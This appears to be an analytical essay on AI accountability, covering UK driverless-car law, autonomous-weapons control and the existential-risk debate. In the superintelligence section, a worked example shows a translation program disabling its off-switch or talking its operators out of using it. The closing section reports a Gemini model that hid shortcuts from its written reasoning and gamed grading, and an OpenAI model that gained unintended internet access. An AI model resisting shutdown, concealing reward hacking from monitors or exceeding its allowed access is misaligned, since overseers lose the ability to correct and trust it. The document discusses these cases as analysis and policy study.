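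The case is harder if the car had told the woman to take over some seconds before the crash. The Act calls this a transition demand. Once the time allowed has run out, she is generally liable again as a driver. But the car must be able to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it hit the van because it failed to do so, she keeps her immunity. She would have to produce some evidence of the failure, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

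A taxi with nobody at the controls has no user-in-charge. Regulations under the Act can require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey, and the passenger has no more responsibility for the driving than a passenger in a black cab.

Blackwood had worried about blaming people for programs they could not understand. The Act largely avoids this by moving responsibility for the driving to a company, which is much the same as Coplin's demand that makers answer for outcomes. It does not meet his other demand, that a person be able to read the rules. The draft safety principles concern behaviour, and the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five themes, such as vehicle control and anticipating hazards. Another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles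 for automated vehicles* (2026), reports that the government decided explainability did not need its own principle.

This is defensible, since nobody can read the rules in a human driver's head either, and courts still manage to judge drivers. But it makes bias harder to detect. A car could be safer than a careful driver on average and still be worse at detecting children or wheelchair users, and an inspector who can't read its rules will find this out only by testing for it or by counting the injured. None of the five themes specifies which of two groups the car should hit.

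Most of this is not yet in operation. Ministers can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. Until then, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge. The UK government opened a consultation on the draft principles only on 17 June 2026, and it closed on 9 September (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The government has delayed full operation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027, according to the Wikipedia entry *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

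One part, a permit scheme for automated taxis and similar services, did take effect on 15 May 2026. In London, the government grants the permit, but Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that no company had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service anywhere in Europe.

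Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but they used the older minicab licensing system. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey even while the software drives. If one of these cars ran into a van, the person in the driver's seat would answer for the driving, as Blackwood described in 2016.

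## The case for worrying about autonomous weapons and superintelligence

Near the end of Coplin's evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Nicola Blackwood pointed out that bias in an AI weapon might do more harm than bias in making tea. She asked whether any uses of AI should be off-limits. Coplin replied that nobody should do anything illegal, and that society had a duty to consider how the technology might destroy life. He agreed that regulation was needed to prevent this, "as with any powerful technology". But he was frustrated that people talked so much about such uses, and said "all the focus" should be on how AI could help with diseases like cancer and with feeding poorer nations.

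Coplin did not name a use he would ban. His appeal to legality doesn't help much either, because governments were already arguing about what the law on AI weapons should be.

### What counts as human control

Richard Moyes had described that argument to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee five weeks earlier, on 24 May 2016. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. The Ministry of Defence had said that British weapons would always be under "human control", and Article 36 wanted it to say "meaningful human control". Tania Mathias asked what the word "meaningful" was for.

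Moyes answered with examples. In the simplest, a person picks out one object and the weapon strikes it. In another, the person specifies a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes any object of that type it finds there. In the most extreme, the weapon carries a broad list of target types and patrols a large area for a long time, so the commander who launched it can't predict where it will strike. A human starts the process in every case, and a government could call all of them human control.

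The law of armed conflict requires commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate. Moyes worried that if one launch could send a weapon after vehicles scattered across several towns, the commander would have to make a single judgement for all of them, and might know very little about most of the places involved. He wanted new international rules that would keep each attack small enough for somebody to judge.

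He was fairly comfortable with some automation, such as a weapon steering itself to a target that a person had specified. He also saw little wrong with a weapon that deactivated itself when it detected a red cross on a nearby vehicle. He thought sensors and computers could make strikes more accurate, which might spare civilians.

None of this conflicts with Coplin's view that people are responsible for what machines do. Moyes even hoped that accountability would help, because an officer who has to answer for a weapon may refuse one that nobody can explain. He added that governments should not rely on this. An officer under orders may not be free to refuse, and one who expects no punishment has less reason to. The two men differ on what deserves attention, and Coplin's answer is weak because a diplomat who spends a week negotiating over autonomous weapons has not taken a week away from cancer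 research.

The negotiations take place in Geneva under the UN convention on conventional weapons. Article 36 complained in *Ensuring meaningful human control* (2016) that Britain was avoiding movement towards an agreement on what human control should mean. The formal group of government experts that Moyes hoped for first met in 2017. It works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty, and by the end of 2025 it had produced only non-binding guiding principles. Its mandate was to work out the elements of an agreement and report to a conference of the convention's members in 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by that year.

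### Why a machine need not be hostile

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence alongside Moyes. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom then directed. He suggested that letting machines decide to take lives might be "a natural bright line", which people should think carefully about crossing even if doing so looked beneficial in the short term. But his main subject was AI that might one day match people in almost every field. Moyes said he had "no idea" when that would happen, and that the issue was largely separate from weapons.

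Cotton-Barratt didn't claim to know either. He told the committee that in surveys of AI researchers, the average expert gave such AI an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it.

The argument for existential risk that his institute was studying owes most to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly as follows.

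1. People may build a superintelligence, which could outdo them at planning, persuasion and writing software.
2. Being good at reaching goals does not make a system's goals good. A very capable system could pursue something trivial or harmful.
3. Developers don't know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, or how to check which goals it has ended up with.
4. Some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring money or computing power.
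5. A system more capable than people might take these steps successfully against their wishes, and they might not get a second chance to correct it.

The fourth step is that a machine can resist its operators without hating them. Suppose a program chooses whichever plan leads to the most translated documents over ten days. It translates 100 a day, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off after the first day. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to translate 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100 = 730 documents. If it spends half a day disabling the switch, it will translate 950. A program that only counts documents will therefore disable the switch, though it has no fear of death and no feelings about its operators. The same arithmetic would apply if it were producing cancer drugs instead.

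An obvious remedy is to penalise the program for touching the switch. That rules out one plan, but the program could also raise the expected number of documents by talking the operators out of using the switch, and the designers would have to anticipate that plan and every other like it. Another remedy, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make the program uncertain about what people want. If it treats the operators' decision to switch it off as good evidence that the translations are doing harm, it no longer counts being switched off as a loss. This is promising, but it depends on developers being able to build in the right kind of uncertainty, which is the same problem as in the third step of the argument.

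The example also assumes a program that ranks plans by a single total and looks ten days ahead. The argument applies much less clearly to a chatbot answering one question, which does not obviously work that way. It applies better to AI agents, which work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. Companies are building these agents because customers want long tasks done for them.

Cotton-Barratt stated the conclusion more cautiously than Bostrom's readers often do. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that reasonable people disagreed about which. He only asked MPs not to assume it would be easy. He thought it was too early to legislate on the long-term questions, and recommended more research and near-term rules that would still make sense if AI became far more powerful.

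More recent statements are blunter. In May 2023, AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes it in full. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

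### Responsibility without control

Both statements address people. The second asks companies to stop building something, which makes sense only if its signatories hold those companies responsible for what they build. So people who worry about superintelligence already accept most of what Coplin said about human choice.

People who worry about these technologies do not accept that responsibility brings control. At Chernobyl in 1986, people had designed the reactor, people ran the test, and a person pressed the emergency shutdown button seconds before the explosion. A Soviet court convicted several of those in charge. People made every choice, but by the end no choice available to the operators would have saved the reactor.

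Coplin's demand that makers answer for outcomes still matters if the risk is real, but it has to apply earlier. Accountability after the fact suits driverless cars, because a company that pays for one crash has a reason to prevent the next. If an AI system causes human extinction, nobody will be left to hold its maker to account, so somebody has to examine the maker's decisions before it trains or releases the system.

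Coplin had better grounds for ignoring superintelligence in 2016 than he would now. At the June hearing he had just heard Rose Luckin tell the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that general intelligence was "a long way" off, and Michael Osborne call it "a very distant prospect". Osborne argued that recent progress had come from applying existing techniques to narrow tasks with plenty of data, such as translation. In May, Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had gone further and said that nobody in the room would be troubled by a *Terminator* scenario in their lifetime.

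These forecasts look poor in hindsight. A single model can now translate, write software and do advanced mathematics, although nobody has built anything that fits Bostrom's description. Cotton-Barratt's view has held up better. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that safety research so far in advance would be premature for most technologies, because it is easier to study something that exists. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large.

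Osborne thought the danger remote, but he unintentionally supported part of the argument. When Mathias asked him whether anyone could build an intelligence aligned with human values, he said that it was hard to know what human values were, and that machine learning had advanced by picking problems with a clear right answer. He found it much harder to imagine an algorithm that understood everything a person wanted. This is close to Bostrom's third step.

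### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Coplin's complaint about framing could be right even if the argument for existential risk is sound, because discussing that risk might still leave less attention for biased algorithms. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, had made a similar point in May, saying that if people went too far down "the sci-fi route", they would miss the effects on jobs and growth.

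The claim became much more common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public debate, quotes a *Nature* editorial which argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords also warned that fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, although in 2016 a technology company's spokesman was asking for less of it.

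Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with short introductions, all on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's present harms, or its benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

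Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read stories about AI causing extinction mostly did not rate present harms lower than people who read nothing. This is evidence against the claim that such stories distract people from present harms. The stories made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and in the first study they also made it seem slightly more capable of causing present harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

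One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. They found no effect when they repeated the question in the larger third study. A small distraction effect on that one measure is possible, but the evidence for it is poor.

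*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

She is right to be cautious, because participants can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one bill to bring forward, or a foundation with a fixed sum to give away, has to choose between them. The experiments also measured answers given soon after participants read five headlines, so they don't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. Nor do they cover newspaper editors, who might drop a story about a biased benefits system to make room for one about the end of the world, leaving readers unaware of the bias. To find out whether any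 of this happens, somebody would have to follow grants, legislation and news coverage over several years.

The study also fits Coplin's complaint only loosely. He counted fear of losing jobs as part of the pointless rhetoric, while Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses among the present harms that extinction talk supposedly hides.

Warnings of extinction may do little to move the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction might do better to talk about the issues Coplin's critics accuse them of neglecting. Officials and donors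 may respond differently.

### Two incidents in 2026

In October 2026 Google described a mistake in training one of its models. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

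Coplin could fairly call this a human error, and Google did much as he would have wanted by publishing it. But the error is a problem for his demand that people be able to inspect the rules behind an outcome. Written reasoning is the nearest thing most developers have to such rules, and here an ordinary training mistake made it less informative while making it look cleaner. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

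For people worried about superintelligence, the incident illustrates the third step of Bostrom's argument on a small scale. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the training partly led it to mention them less often. Nothing suggests that the model set out to deceive anybody, since a penalty on mentioning shortcuts would be enough to produce this result. The incident is also less serious than a model resisting its makers. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

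The other incident was at OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The company wanted this documentation to become a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admitted that AI was not yet ready for the same rigour. In late October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company was ending live internet access during such training after a series of incidents.

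The pause supports Coplin in one respect, because the training stopped when people at OpenAI decided to stop it. It is also clear who was responsible, and a written safety case would give outsiders something to hold the company to. That is more definite accountability than anything he proposed to MPs.

But OpenAI had not meant the model to have that access, so the company's responsibility for the model had not been enough to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had to build that ability, and it works only if a person or monitoring program notices the problem and gives the order. With today's models, 35 seconds is probably quick enough. Problems would be harder to notice with a model that, like Google's, took shortcuts without mentioning them.
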